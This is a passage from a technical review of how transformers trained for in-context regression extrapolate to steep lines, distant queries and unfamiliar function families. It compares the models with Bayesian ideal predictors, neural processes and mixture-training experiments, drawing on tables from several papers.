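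Concentration is not necessarily a mistake, because two noiseless examples are enough to determine a line exactly. But each position in these prompts holds either an input or a function value, so two positions contain at most one complete example. The measurement also covers only the first of 12 layers, and later layers can gather information from more examples.

#### What happens when the attention is flatter

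If concentrated attention caused the failure, spreading the attention more evenly should reduce it. Dividing all the scores by a temperature T above 1 before the softmax does this. Setting T = 5 after training made the model for straight lines worse at every spread in the table. With T at a million, which makes the weights nearly uniform, the MSE was 0.27 at spread 1 and 41 at spread 10. Retraining with flatter attention restored the accuracy on familiar functions but not on steep ones.

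Changing the type of attention made little difference either. Naim and colleagues retrained models with linear attention, its variant CosFormer, and sparsemax and entmax, which can give positions a weight of exactly zero. At spread 10, the MSE was between 28 and 38. The standard model's result varied by about 2 between test seeds, so the smaller differences mean little.

The most informative result is that the model with linear attention failed in much the same way, even though it has no softmax and the inequality above therefore does not apply to it. A single layer of linear attention handles larger coefficients perfectly, as the derivation at the start showed. The full model presumably loses this property because it still contains normalisation and MLPs, whose outputs are not proportional to their inputs.

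There is therefore little reason left to think that attention concentration causes the failure on steep functions. Whether it causes the failure on distant queries is still open, because Naim and colleagues measured the concentration as the query moved outwards but tested the remedies only with larger coefficients. The failure also occurs in two-layer attention-only models, so it does not require MLPs, but this does not establish that attention causes it.

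#### A very large query

A lemma in the same paper describes what one softmax layer does as the query x grows without limit. It makes the strong assumptions that every number in the prompt passes through the same linear embedding and that there are no biases, position encodings or normalisation. The score between the query and a context number xⱼ is then αxxⱼ, and the query's score with itself is αx², where α is a constant specific to the attention head.

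If α is positive, the query's own score wins. With α = 0.1, a query of 20 scores 40 with itself but at most 10 with context numbers no larger than 5, so nearly all the weight goes to the query. If α is negative, the weight goes to the smallest number in the context when x is large and positive, and to the largest when x is large and negative. Adding up the heads gives

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x)=x\,a+b_\pm+(\text{a term that vanishes})$$

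The vector a depends on the weights and the number of examples, but not on the examples themselves. The contents of the examples affect only b, which does not grow with x.

The standard transformer violates several of these assumptions. In particular, it normalises vectors before computing the scores, which keeps the scores bounded. The argument about the residual stream still leads to the same conclusion. For a distant query x, the stream at the query position consists almost entirely of the query's own embedding, which is x times a fixed vector. The final normalisation removes the length and leaves only the direction, so the prediction approaches one limit for large positive queries and another for large negative ones, whatever the context contains.

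The ten-input experiment on random neural networks fits this account. For each of 20 combinations of function and context, Naim and colleagues held 40 examples fixed and moved the query outwards along each coordinate axis. The predictions settled at finite values that differed between axes and between the two directions along an axis, as expected if each coordinate has its own embedding vector.

### Two kinds of plateau

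The limits for distant queries in the straight-line model already counted against the conjecture that boundary values are memorised training extremes. Naim and colleagues estimated these limits for the other degrees too, again in models with small MLPs at the input and output:

| Degree | Largest possible training value | Limit for large positive queries | Limit for large negative queries |
|---|---|---|---|
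| 1 | 2 | −0.39 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.48 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.35 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 5 | −1.13 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 6 | −2.39 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 7 | −0.46 | 0.48 |

None of the limits is close to a training extreme, and they do not grow steadily with the degree. They also cannot be the bound B from the theorem, because a model that is accurate on familiar lines must be able to output values near 2, so its B is at least about 2.

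The ceiling for steep functions can have a different cause from the limits for distant queries. During pretraining, the model tested on the line 9x learned to produce outputs up to almost 30 and was never rewarded for a larger one, so it could plausibly have a ceiling near 30 without storing a maximum. For a very distant query, the prediction depends on the direction of the query's embedding after normalisation. Pretraining includes no such queries, so it does not steer that limit towards any particular value. In both cases, the architecture guarantees that predictions are bounded, and the level at which they flatten is an unintended result of training.

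### What ReLU networks do instead

Some neural networks extrapolate linearly instead of flattening. In earlier work, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary MLPs trained on a single function, with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), and no normalisation. Outside the training data, the predictions quickly became linear along every direction from the origin. In the experiments, a linear fit explained more than 99% of the variation in these predictions.

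"How Neural Networks Extrapolate" (Xu et al., 2021) proves that two-layer ReLU networks approach a linear function along any direction from the origin, under the idealised assumptions of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. At a distance t from the origin, the local slope differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t. Such networks therefore fail on quadratics, cosines and square roots outside the training range, however well they fit inside it.

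Feedforward ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues restricted some coordinates of the training data to positive values, the extrapolation error became much larger. Similarly, a transformer pretrained on inputs between 0 and 1 failed on inputs between −1 and 0, although these were no larger in magnitude.

Fitting a line in context is harder than learning one fixed line, because the network has to multiply an estimated slope by the query. If both numbers double, their product quadruples, but the output of a ReLU network that takes them as inputs would only about double when the inputs are large enough. This may partly explain why the set-based network failed even though its output was unbounded.

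Xu and colleagues concluded that a network extrapolates when its architecture or input features already contain the nonlinear operations that the task needs, so the trained parts only have to learn linear functions. They supported this with graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects. With suitable operations built in, these networks could find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training.

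### Building the fitting rule into the network

The ridge-regression hybrid of Naim and colleagues follows the same principle. It adds a constant to the transformer's 16 features. If Ψ is the matrix of features for the context inputs, y the list of context values and ψ the features of the query, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\psi^\top(\Psi^\top\Psi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^\top y,\qquad \lambda=0.001$$

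The network computes a new matrix inverse for each prompt, which provides the division that a fixed step size lacks. The function values do not affect the features and appear only once, at the end of the formula, so multiplying them by α multiplies the prediction by exactly α, whatever the transformer has learned. This explains why the hybrid's error stays low on steep lines.

This guarantee covers only the scale of the function values. The features still come from a transformer trained on inputs between −1 and 1, and the equations don't require them to vary linearly outside that range. If the transformer ends in a normalisation layer, as the standard one does, the features are bounded, so for any given context the prediction again stays within a fixed range, however far the query is from the training inputs.

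## What the best possible predictor would do outside the data

Least squares fits noiseless lines of any slope exactly, so it is a natural standard for these models. But pretraining only minimizes average error on the sampled prompts, and a network could reach the lowest possible average and still fail on steep lines. Comparing a transformer's predictions with those of such an ideal network helps show which failures come from the pretraining distribution and which come from the transformer.

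### Why squared error leads to the posterior mean

Take a prompt P with query x, and consider all the functions that could have produced its context, weighted by how probable each one is. The weighted average of their values at x is the posterior mean, m. For any prediction ŷ, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y-f(x))^2\mid P\big]=(\hat y-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid P\big)$$

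The second term does not depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is ŷ = m. For example, if the context leaves two functions equally likely and their values at the query are 4 and 10, the best prediction is 7, although neither function has that value there.

The pretraining loss averages this error over prompts, so a network that minimised it exactly would output the posterior mean on essentially every prompt that pretraining can produce. Its answers on a set of prompts with total probability zero do not affect the loss, so two networks could both minimise the loss exactly while one predicts 0 and the other predicts a million for the same impossible prompt. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024) therefore states the result only for functions that pretraining could sample.

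### A line steeper than any in pretraining

Suppose pretraining uses lines f(x) = ax through the origin, with slopes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the test line has slope 3. Without noise, no pretraining function fits the context, so the posterior mean is undefined. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the function values makes every context possible in theory, so the posterior mean is defined.

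Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and S the sum of the squared context inputs. Between −1 and 1, the probability density of the slope given the context is then proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{S\,(a-3)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

and it is zero elsewhere. This density rises so steeply towards a = 1 that nearly all the probability lies just below 1, and the average slope is about 1 − σ²/(2S). With σ = 0.1 and ten inputs spread over [−1, 1], S is about 3.3 and the ideal slope is 0.9985. As the noise shrinks, the slope tends to 1 and the NMSE to (3 − 1)²/3², or 4/9.

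With slopes drawn from a standard Gaussian instead, the ideal slope is

$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{S+\sigma^2}$$

For the same context, ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.99, and the NMSE is about 0.00001. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives this estimator for functions of many inputs. The relative error is the same at every scale, so a true slope of 300 would give an estimate of 299.

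The two ideal predictors receive the same context and differ only in which slopes they allow. The first predictor also fails the scale equivariance test that Naim and colleagues applied to their transformers, because its slope cannot exceed 1 however large the context values become.

### Does saturation show that a model has not learned regression?

The ideal predictor for lines with bounded slopes does regression perfectly under that assumption, and its slope still saturates. Flattened predictions therefore don't show that a transformer never learned to fit lines.

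The same comparison applies to the main test of Naim and colleagues, in which the model is pretrained on lines a + bx with coefficients between −1 and 1. The posterior mean is an average of such lines, so its coefficients are also between −1 and 1. The best possible predictor with this restriction replaces each coefficient outside the range with the nearest limit. If the test coefficients are uniform between −s and s, its NMSE is (1 − 1/s)³.

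| NMSE | Spread 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best line from the pretraining function range | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Transformer of Naim and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The transformer's errors on steep lines are large compared with those of least squares, but at every spread they are smaller than those of an ideal network that had learned exactly what its pretraining distribution implies.

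The transformer also differs from the ideal predictor in that it limits the output rather than the slope. For the line 9x and pretraining coefficients between −5 and 5, the ideal prediction is close to 5x. At x = 2, that gives about 10, while the true value is 18. The transformer in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* was roughly right at that point, and its predictions flattened only when the true value passed 30.

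Models pretrained on Gaussian coefficients seem to provide a cleaner test, because their ideal predictor doesn't saturate. These models also failed. On the line 10x, the 12-layer model's output flattened at about ±13.7. But slopes that steep were almost certainly never sampled in pretraining. The largest of 32 million standard Gaussian slopes is typically about 5.5, and a slope beyond 10 has a probability of about 10⁻²³. No realistic amount of pretraining could distinguish a Gaussian from a distribution that stops at 6.

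A rough calculation supports this reply. A predictor that always chose the best line with both coefficients between −5.5 and 5.5 would have an MSE of about 0.3, 6 and 76 at spreads of 3, 5 and 10. The 12-layer transformer's errors were 0.3, 2.9 and 73.5. The size of these errors is therefore no evidence that the transformer does worse than regression over the coefficients it was trained on.

The pretraining distribution does not fully explain the predictions on the line 10x, which flatten at 13.7. A predictor with a maximum slope of 5.5 would keep rising past that level, so the flattening must come from the network. Saturation by itself shows that a model has not learned least squares for all lines, which the pretraining objective does not require.

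### When a flat prediction is correct

For some functions, the right prediction far from the context is flat. A **Gaussian process** is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice for smooth functions with average value zero is

$$k(x,x')=s^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

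where s is the typical size of the values and ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar. Let K be the matrix of covariances between the context inputs, k(x) the list of covariances between the query and each of them, and y the context values. The posterior mean and variance at the query are

$$m(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad v(x)=s^2-k(x)^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k(x)$$

As the query moves away from the context, every entry of k(x) shrinks to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean of zero and the variance returns to s².

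With s = ℓ = 1, no noise and the single example (0, 2), the prediction is 1.21 at the query 1, 0.27 at 2 and 0.02 at 3. Its standard deviation grows from 0.80 to 0.99 and then to almost 1. At a query of 3, the example has almost no effect on the prediction. The best possible NMSE there, over many such functions, is close to 1, although the same score on straight lines would mean that the model had learned nothing useful.

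The kernel determines whether the context helps predict values far from the examples. Lines with standard Gaussian coefficients are a Gaussian process too, with kernel 1 + xx′, which grows as the inputs get larger. For functions that repeat with a known period p, the kernel can depend on sin²(π(x − x′)/p), which is zero whenever two inputs are a whole number of periods apart, so an example can determine the value a hundred periods away.

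Whether a flat prediction is wrong depends on the functions used in pretraining. It was wrong for the model that Naim and colleagues trained on straight lines, and that model's predictions for distant queries did not even approach the prior mean, which is zero.

### How closely trained transformers match the ideal

In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) trained transformers to approximate such posteriors. Their prior-data fitted networks learn from sampled functions as described earlier, but output a whole probability distribution for the query value. The distribution is a bar chart whose bars are equally probable before any data are seen. If the values have no upper or lower limit, half of a bell curve replaces the bar at each end.

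The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density the network assigns to the true value. Müller and colleagues prove that the expected loss is the cross-entropy between the correct distribution and the predicted one. If the network can represent the correct distribution exactly, the expected loss is lowest when the network predicts that distribution for every context and query where it is defined.

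In a test on Gaussian processes, the network's predicted means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved when the network was trained on more data sets. The network can also express wide uncertainty, which a single predicted number cannot show. But both the training and the test inputs came from the unit cube, so the close match does not show that the network would return to the prior mean at an input of 3.

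Panwar and colleagues compared ordinary in-context models with the posterior mean. In one experiment, they pretrained a transformer on a mixture of two groups of linear functions of ten inputs. The first coefficient was 3 in one group and −3 in the other, and the other nine were standard Gaussian. Before any examples, the posterior mean of the first coefficient is zero, a value that no pretraining function has. As examples arrive, the posterior mean moves towards the correct group. The coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions were almost identical to the posterior mean at every context length.

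They also studied functions of one input between −5 and 5, built from sine and cosine waves:

$$f(x)=a_0+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(a_n\cos\frac{n\pi x}{5}+b_n\sin\frac{n\pi x}{5}\Big)$$

To find out which frequencies the transformer was biased toward, Panwar and colleagues computed how much of each frequency was in its predictions over a set of inputs.

When every pretraining function could use all ten frequencies, the model's predictions after two examples contained all ten in similar amounts. After 21 examples from a function with a maximum frequency of 4, the higher frequencies had almost disappeared. In a second experiment, pretraining mixed families with maximum frequencies from 1 to 10. This made low frequencies more common in pretraining, because frequency 1 occurs in all the families and frequency 10 in only one. The model's predictions then favoured low frequencies when it had few examples.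 When high frequencies were more common in pretraining, the predictions favoured high frequencies instead.

The model's preference for smooth functions thus came from its pretraining data, not from a fixed property of transformers. Given the same sparse context, whether a model interpolates with a smooth curve or a rapidly varying one should also depend on which functions were common in pretraining.

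### Generalising beyond a finite set of functions

The posterior mean is always an average of pretraining functions. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behaviour in a trained GPT-2 model. On unfamiliar functions, the model's predictions resembled those of a function from the pretraining families fitted to the context by gradient descent.

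Raventós and colleagues found a case where transformers do better than this on new functions. They drew a fixed set of coefficient vectors for linear functions of eight inputs from a standard Gaussian and used only those in pretraining. Each prompt had up to 16 examples, with a noise variance of 0.25. The ideal predictor for this set averages the stored vectors and gives more weight to those that fit the context well:

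$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_j \omega_j\, w^{(j)}}{\sum_j \omega_j},\qquad \omega_j=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i-w^{(j)}\!\cdot x_i)^2\Big)$$

For new vectors drawn from the full Gaussian, the ideal predictor is ridge regression.

With up to about 64 pretraining functions, the transformer behaved like the weighted average and did poorly on new functions. With more functions, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the weighted average did. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold by training longer or on larger batches without adding functions. This extra training brought the model closer to the weighted average below about 2¹⁴ functions, but closer to ridge regression above 2¹⁵, even though the weighted average has a lower pretraining loss.

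The model therefore generalised because it did not reach the minimum of its objective. Limited memory, which would blur the stored vectors together, does not seem to explain this. Raventós and colleagues tested a blurred version of the weighted average, with the amount of blurring chosen to work best on new functions, and the transformer still did better.

The threshold rose only to about 2¹⁵ functions for 16 inputs and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the number of vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold, and adding layers or widening the embeddings raised it in small networks.

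This is generalisation to unseen functions, but those functions barely extend the pretraining range because they come from the same Gaussian as the stored ones. The experiment shows that a transformer can interpolate between thousands of examples, but it does not test coefficients ten times as large as those in pretraining.

Generalisation can also be temporary. Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment and tracked the model's error on new functions during pretraining. With 2⁷ to 2¹¹ pretraining functions, the model first matched ridge regression on new functions, then got worse as it specialised in the ones it was trained on. With 2¹² or more, it did not lose its ability to generalise.

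Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a similar pattern in two-layer transformers that predict sequences from Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the previous one. They identify two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower threshold, the part of the network that memorises forms before the part that generalises. Between the two, the network first generalises and later memorises. Above the upper threshold, it appears unable to store the individual chains reliably, and it continues to generalise. Markov chains are a different task from regression, but if regression works the same way, this would fit with larger networks needing more functions before they generalise.

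### Leaving the pretraining range

The sphere experiments of Goddard and colleagues go outside the pretraining function range. Their test functions included vectors 175 degrees from the centre of the pretraining cap. For a model pretrained on a 120-degree cap, the nearest pretraining function is 55 degrees away. Predicting with that function gives an MSE of 2 − 2cos 55°, or about 0.85, while always answering zero gives 1. The transformer's error was far lower, so it can't have been computing the posterior mean for its cap.

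Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about 120 degrees in both three and ten dimensions, even though a 120-degree cap covers only 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The angle was also the same for networks with two, three and ten layers. Adding noise with variance 0.25 moved the transition to about 135 degrees.

Specialisation also had a benefit when there were few examples. Models pretrained on narrow caps then predicted functions from their cap more accurately than least squares did, because they needed less evidence to identify the function. Models pretrained on wide caps did not have this advantage.

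Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of pretraining functions and the width of the cap together. Models trained on too few functions failed on new ones even inside the cap, and models trained on a wide cap succeeded outside it only when there were enough functions. The number of functions and their variety therefore matter separately, so a model may learn less about extrapolation from a million similar lines than from a smaller but more varied set.

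These results do not contradict the failures on steep lines. The vectors on the sphere all have the same length, so the model has to handle new directions but not larger function values. Both experiments show trained transformers going beyond the posterior mean for their pretraining functions, but neither shows how far this extends. Because the training objective puts no weight on unfamiliar prompts, that depends on the network and how it was trained.

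### Neural processes and built-in symmetry

A designer can narrow this freedom by building a symmetry into the network. Research on **neural processes** has developed this approach. These models train on many sampled functions and learn to map a context to a predictive distribution for each query, much like prior-data fitted networks. In a transformer neural process, the queries attend to the context but not to one another.

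**Translation equivariance** means that shifting all the inputs by the same distance shifts the predictions with them. The convolutional version (ConvCNP) has this property because it applies the same filter at every location. The translation-equivariant transformer (TETNP) uses the differences between inputs in its attention, which stay the same when all the inputs shift together. A context between 100 and 102 is then no harder than one between 0 and 2. The symmetry does not help with a query farther from the context than any in pretraining, because that difference is still outside the pretraining range.

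Shifting the inputs is also useful only if the functions are equally probable after a shift, as they are for the smooth Gaussian process above. Lines with limited coefficients do not have this property. For the line 2x + 1 with a context spread over [7, 9], moving the inputs back by 8 gives 2x + 17 on [−1, 1]. The inputs are now familiar, but the function is not, because its intercept is far outside a pretraining range of −5 to 5.

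Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes*, add information about repeating patterns. Their model, STNP, measures how strongly the context values vary at each of 128 frequencies. A small network groups these into six components, each with a weight w, a central frequency μ and a spread δ. The model then samples frequencies from the components and gives the transformer the sine and cosine of each input at those frequencies. On average, the similarity between the features of two inputs a distance τ apart is

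$$\sum_q w_q\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\delta_q^2\tau^2\big)\cos(\mu_q\tau)$$

The attention layers therefore receive similar features for inputs one period apart, even if those inputs are far from each other. The similarity fades with distance when the spread δ is large, which is reasonable because a small error in the estimated frequency becomes a large error in phase after many periods. Once the frequencies are fixed, shifting all the inputs by the same amount doesn't change how similar their features are, but the full model also receives the original inputs through another branch.

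Chen and colleagues compared the models by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density each model gave to the true values, where higher is better. The periodic test used at least 20 context examples.

| Model | Built-in structure | Smooth functions | Sawtooth waves | Periodic functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer neural process | none of these | 1.39 | −0.16 | −0.35 |
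| ConvCNP | translation | 1.31 | 1.94 | −0.01 |
| TETNP | translation | 1.39 | 2.70 | 0.20 |
| STNP | frequencies from the context | 1.41 | 2.92 | 1.12 |

On smooth functions, the added structure makes little difference. On sawtooth waves, translation equivariance accounts for most of the gain. On periodic functions, STNP scores 0.92 higher than TETNP, which means it assigns about 2.5 times as much density to the true values, as a geometric average. Enlarging the plain transformer from 0.25 million to 2 million weights did not improve its score on periodic functions, and neither did giving it sine and cosine features with the same frequencies for every prompt.

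All these scores are for inputs between −2 and 2, the pretraining range. For inputs outside this range, Chen and colleagues plot predictions for a sawtooth wave and a periodic function, and STNP follows the true functions more closely than two competing models do. Individual plots are much weaker evidence than an average over many functions, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

The forecasting tests measure extrapolation beyond the context. In one, the models received 96 hourly values of electricity consumption and predicted the next 96. The MSE was 0.179 for STNP, 0.283 for TETNP and 1.012 for the plain transformer neural process. The models had been trained to predict beyond the context, on windows with the same layout. STNP's advantage over specialised forecasting models was less consistent. On ETTh1, a data set of measurements from an electrical transformer, its MSE was 0.539,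 compared with 0.449 for Autoformer, a network designed for time series.

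## Predicting functions of a kind absent from training

A function can be new to a model even if its inputs, coefficients and values are all of ordinary size. For a model pretrained only on sine waves, a parabola between −1 and 1 contains no unusual numbers, but its shape is new. The model must extrapolate from one family of functions to another, and widening the numerical range used in pretraining does not help.

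### Choosing among known families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), pretrained transformers on mixtures of several function families. The model had to infer from the examples both the family a function came from and the specific function within it.

Two examples can be enough for this. Suppose the families are φ sin x and φ cos x, where φ is an unknown weight. The example (π/4, 0.5) fits both families, with φ at about 0.71. A second example, (π/2, 0.71), fits only the sine, because the cosine is zero there. The posterior mean makes the same choice gradually:

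$$\hat y=\sum_k P(\text{family }k\mid\text{context})\,\hat y_k$$

Here ŷₖ is the best prediction if the function belongs to family k. As evidence for one family grows, that family's probability approaches 1 and the weights of the other predictions in the sum approach 0.

The transformers came close to this optimum for families that were common in pretraining. *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* reports that when the mixture was balanced, having to identify the family added almost no error. For rare families, the error did not always fall with more examples.

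The models did much worse on weighted averages of functions from the families they were trained on. *Can Transformer Models Generalize Via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* concludes that success may depend more on what the pretraining mixture covers than on a general ability of the architecture.

### Adding one combination to pretraining

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked whether a small change to the mixture would fix this. They distinguish three levels of generalisation:

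- **Intra-task generalisation** is accuracy on new functions from a trained family, such as φ sin x with a new φ.
- **Intra-problem generalisation** is accuracy on new combinations of families after pretraining on some other combinations.
- **Inter-problem generalisation** is accuracy on combinations after pretraining on single families only.

Zhang and colleagues used four base families, φ sin x, φ cos x, φ sin 2x and φ cos 2x, with inputs between −π and π. The baseline transformer trained on these and on φ sin 3x. The other transformer, which they call ComFuncLearner, trained on the base families and on sums of sin x and sin 2x. Both trained on five families and the same number of examples. The researchers also scaled up a fifth of the baseline's functions so that it would train on values as large as those of the sums.

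The table gives the squared error after 31 to 40 examples. The last column is for random guesses within the function's range of values.

| Test function | Baseline | ComFuncLearner | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base functions, mean | 0.00002 | 0.00004 | 0.042 |
| sin x with sin 2x | 0.039 | 0.0001 | 0.098 |
| sin x with cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| sin x with cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
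| cos x with sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| cos x with cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| sin 2x with cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| All four | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |
| Combinations, mean | 0.049 | 0.0015 | 0.156 |

The mean over combinations includes sin x with sin 2x, which ComFuncLearner was trained on. Without that combination, the mean error is 0.051 for the baseline and 0.0017 for ComFuncLearner, still about a thirtyfold difference. On the combination of all four functions, the baseline's error was about half that of a random guess, roughly the error from always predicting the function's average.

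The baseline did best on pairs with the same frequency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sin x and cos x are too similar for their separate contributions to matter much. Another possible reason is that a sin x + b cos x is always a single sine wave shifted sideways, so it still resembles the base functions, while a sum of two different frequencies has a shape that no single wave has.

Products of base functions were harder to predict, but including other products in pretraining again reduced the error. On sin x · cos 2x, which was absent from every model's training, the baseline's error was 0.023. It fell to 0.0076 with one other product in pretraining and to 0.0022 with four, with the total amount of training unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers achieve intra-task and intra-problem generalisation but not inter-problem generalisation, and they found the same pattern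 in a fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a large language model.

### How robust is the advantage?

Their supplementary tests give much less uniform results:

| Pretraining comparison | Baseline, combinations | ComFuncLearner, combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.049 | 0.0015 |
| Baseline without sin 3x | 0.0033 | 0.0027 |
| Same, but practising sin x with cos x | 0.0041 | 0.00002 |
| Polynomials in place of waves | 0.0047 | 0.0032 |

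When the baseline trained on the four base families alone, the gap between the two models nearly disappeared, and the baseline did better on four of the seven combinations. Zhang and colleagues describe this result as consistent with their main conclusion, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that training on one combination determines whether a model succeeds. Both models were also far less accurate on base functions here than in the main experiment, which weakens the comparison. When sin x and cos x were the pair combined in training, the model trained on the combination regained its advantage, which was almost two-hundredfold.

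Training on a combination therefore seems to help, but how much depends heavily on the combination and on what else is in the mixture. The thirtyfold figure isn't necessarily typical.

The effect may not be specific to transformers either. Zhang and colleagues also trained an MLP and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the shape of its activation functions, to predict one value from 39 examples. Training on a combination reduced both networks' error on combinations about tenfold. But it also greatly reduced their error on base functions, so they may simply have trained better overall.

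### Correct examples that make predictions worse

Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts in which the query and the function were like those in training but some of the examples were not. They kept the query between −π and π and added ten examples with correct function values and inputs between π and 2π in absolute value.

The baseline's error on base functions rose from 0.00005 to between 0.16 and 0.21, depending on the position of the prediction. These higher errors are roughly four to five times the error of a random guess in the main experiment. ComFuncLearner's error rose less, from 0.00009 to between 0.003 and 0.015.

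The added examples should have been harmless, because all four base functions repeat every 2π. Each function has the same value at 1.5π as at −0.5π, which is an ordinary input. A model that had learned that these functions are periodic could have used the extra examples like any others.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models after adding 10 to the values in the extra examples, which made them badly wrong. The baseline's error was between 0.14 and 0.23, about the same as with correct values. The extra examples evidently hurt this model because their inputs were unfamiliar, and their values hardly mattered. ComFuncLearner's error was about three times as large with the wrong values as with the correct ones, so it did respond to the values.

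A model can predict poorly even when the query lies inside both the context range and the pretraining input range, because part of the context lies outside the pretraining range.

### Polynomials of unseen degree

Polynomials can be ordered by degree. Naim and colleagues pretrained models on different sets of degrees and tested them on degrees 1 to 8. One model trained on degrees 1 to 5, another on degrees 1, 3 and 5, a third on only degrees 1 and 9, and a fourth on degree 5 alone.

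The models with gaps between their trained degrees sometimes did better on the intermediate degrees when the coefficients grew. Degrees above the highest trained one remained difficult under every training schedule.

Naim and colleagues warn that this is not a clean test of interpolation and extrapolation between degrees, because the models trained on one degree at a time, in increasing order. The third model, for example, spent 250,000 steps on straight lines and then 250,000 on degree 9. During the later stage, the error on earlier degrees could rise again, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model that scores poorly on a low degree may therefore have predicted it well earlier in training. Naim and colleagues say that separating forgetting from a failure to interpolate or extrapolate would require training on all the degrees together.

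In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained first on base functions and then on combinations had an error of 0.0055 on base functions, compared with 0.00002 when the two were mixed throughout training.

The degree tests also differ in how new the test functions are. A polynomial of degree 5 is a polynomial of degree 9 with four zero coefficients, so intermediate degrees lie within the range of the highest trained family. Higher degrees do not, but the difference can be tiny. Between −1 and 1, the best approximation of x⁶ by a polynomial of degree 5 has a mean squared error (MSE) of about 0.0004. If x⁶ has a random coefficient between −1 and 1, the average MSE is about 0.0001. The transformer trained on degree 5 has an MSE of 0.0006 on its own family, so a missing x⁶ term can't explain a large error on this interval. On a wider interval it would, because x⁶ soon outgrows any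 polynomial of degree 5.

### Is a combination of known families an interpolation?

Predicting ½ sin x + ½ sin 2x counts as interpolation if the convex hull criterion is applied to functions instead of inputs. The function is a weighted average of two pretraining functions, so it lies inside their hull. The baseline would then be failing to interpolate.

Measured by distance, however, even the closest base functions leave half of the combination's average squared value unexplained, an NMSE of 0.5. These functions are ½ sin x and ½ sin 2x, because sin x and sin 2x are orthogonal (their product averages to zero over a full period). Each base family is a line through the origin in the space of functions. The combinations fill the planes between these lines, and the baseline's training included none of them.

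By contrast, a polynomial of degree 6 is outside the hull of all polynomials of degree 5, yet very close to one of them between −1 and 1. Hull membership is therefore an unreliable guide to difficulty for functions, as it is for inputs. Reporting how well the best pretraining function fits the test function is more informative, as is counting a combination as a new family if pretraining contained only its parts.

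Given many examples with a little noise, the ideal predictor, which is the posterior mean, approaches the pretraining function that fits them best. An ideal network trained only on single waves would therefore have an NMSE of about 0.5 on this combination. Zhang and colleagues observe that a model typically follows one of the two components on such combinations. The baseline's failure is thus roughly what we would expect from its pretraining data.

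ComFuncLearner's result is more surprising. None of its pretraining families combined sin x with cos 2x, and an ideal predictor for those families would also miss half of that function. Yet ComFuncLearner had an error of only 0.0002, compared with 0.095 for a random guess. Like the models that Goddard and colleagues pretrained on wide caps, it generalized further than the posterior mean for its pretraining functions would.

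### Learning how functions change into one another

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, try to make such generalisation systematic. Their Relational Task Extrapolator predicts a new function by starting from a known one, the anchor, and applying a change that it has learned from pairs of training functions:

$$\hat y=\Psi(x,\,f_{\text{anchor}},\,\phi)$$

Here Ψ is a trained network and φ describes the change. Suppose training uses lines θx with slopes between −1 and 1. In every pair of training lines, raising the slope by φ adds φx to the value. To predict 3x, the method can take the anchor x and a change of 2. Both occur in training, since going from −x to x is also a change of 2, but they never occur together. Ousherovitch and Wang call this an out-of-combination problem, which they expect to be easier than one with an unfamiliar slope.

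The method usually has to find the anchor and the change from a few examples. For families with continuous parameters, it turns the examples into a vector with Task2Vec, which describes a data set by how sensitive a pretrained network's output is to each weight. The anchor is the training function with the nearest vector, and the change is the difference between the two vectors. For combinations and higher degrees, a second network proposes pairs, and the method keeps the one that best fits the examples.

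| Test | Standard network, MSE | Relational method, MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratics with new parameters | 120,000 | 733 |
| Cubics with new parameters | 2.86 | 1.53 |
| Sine waves with a trend, new parameters | 0.28 | 0.051 |
| Exponentials with new parameters | 1.25 | 0.80 |
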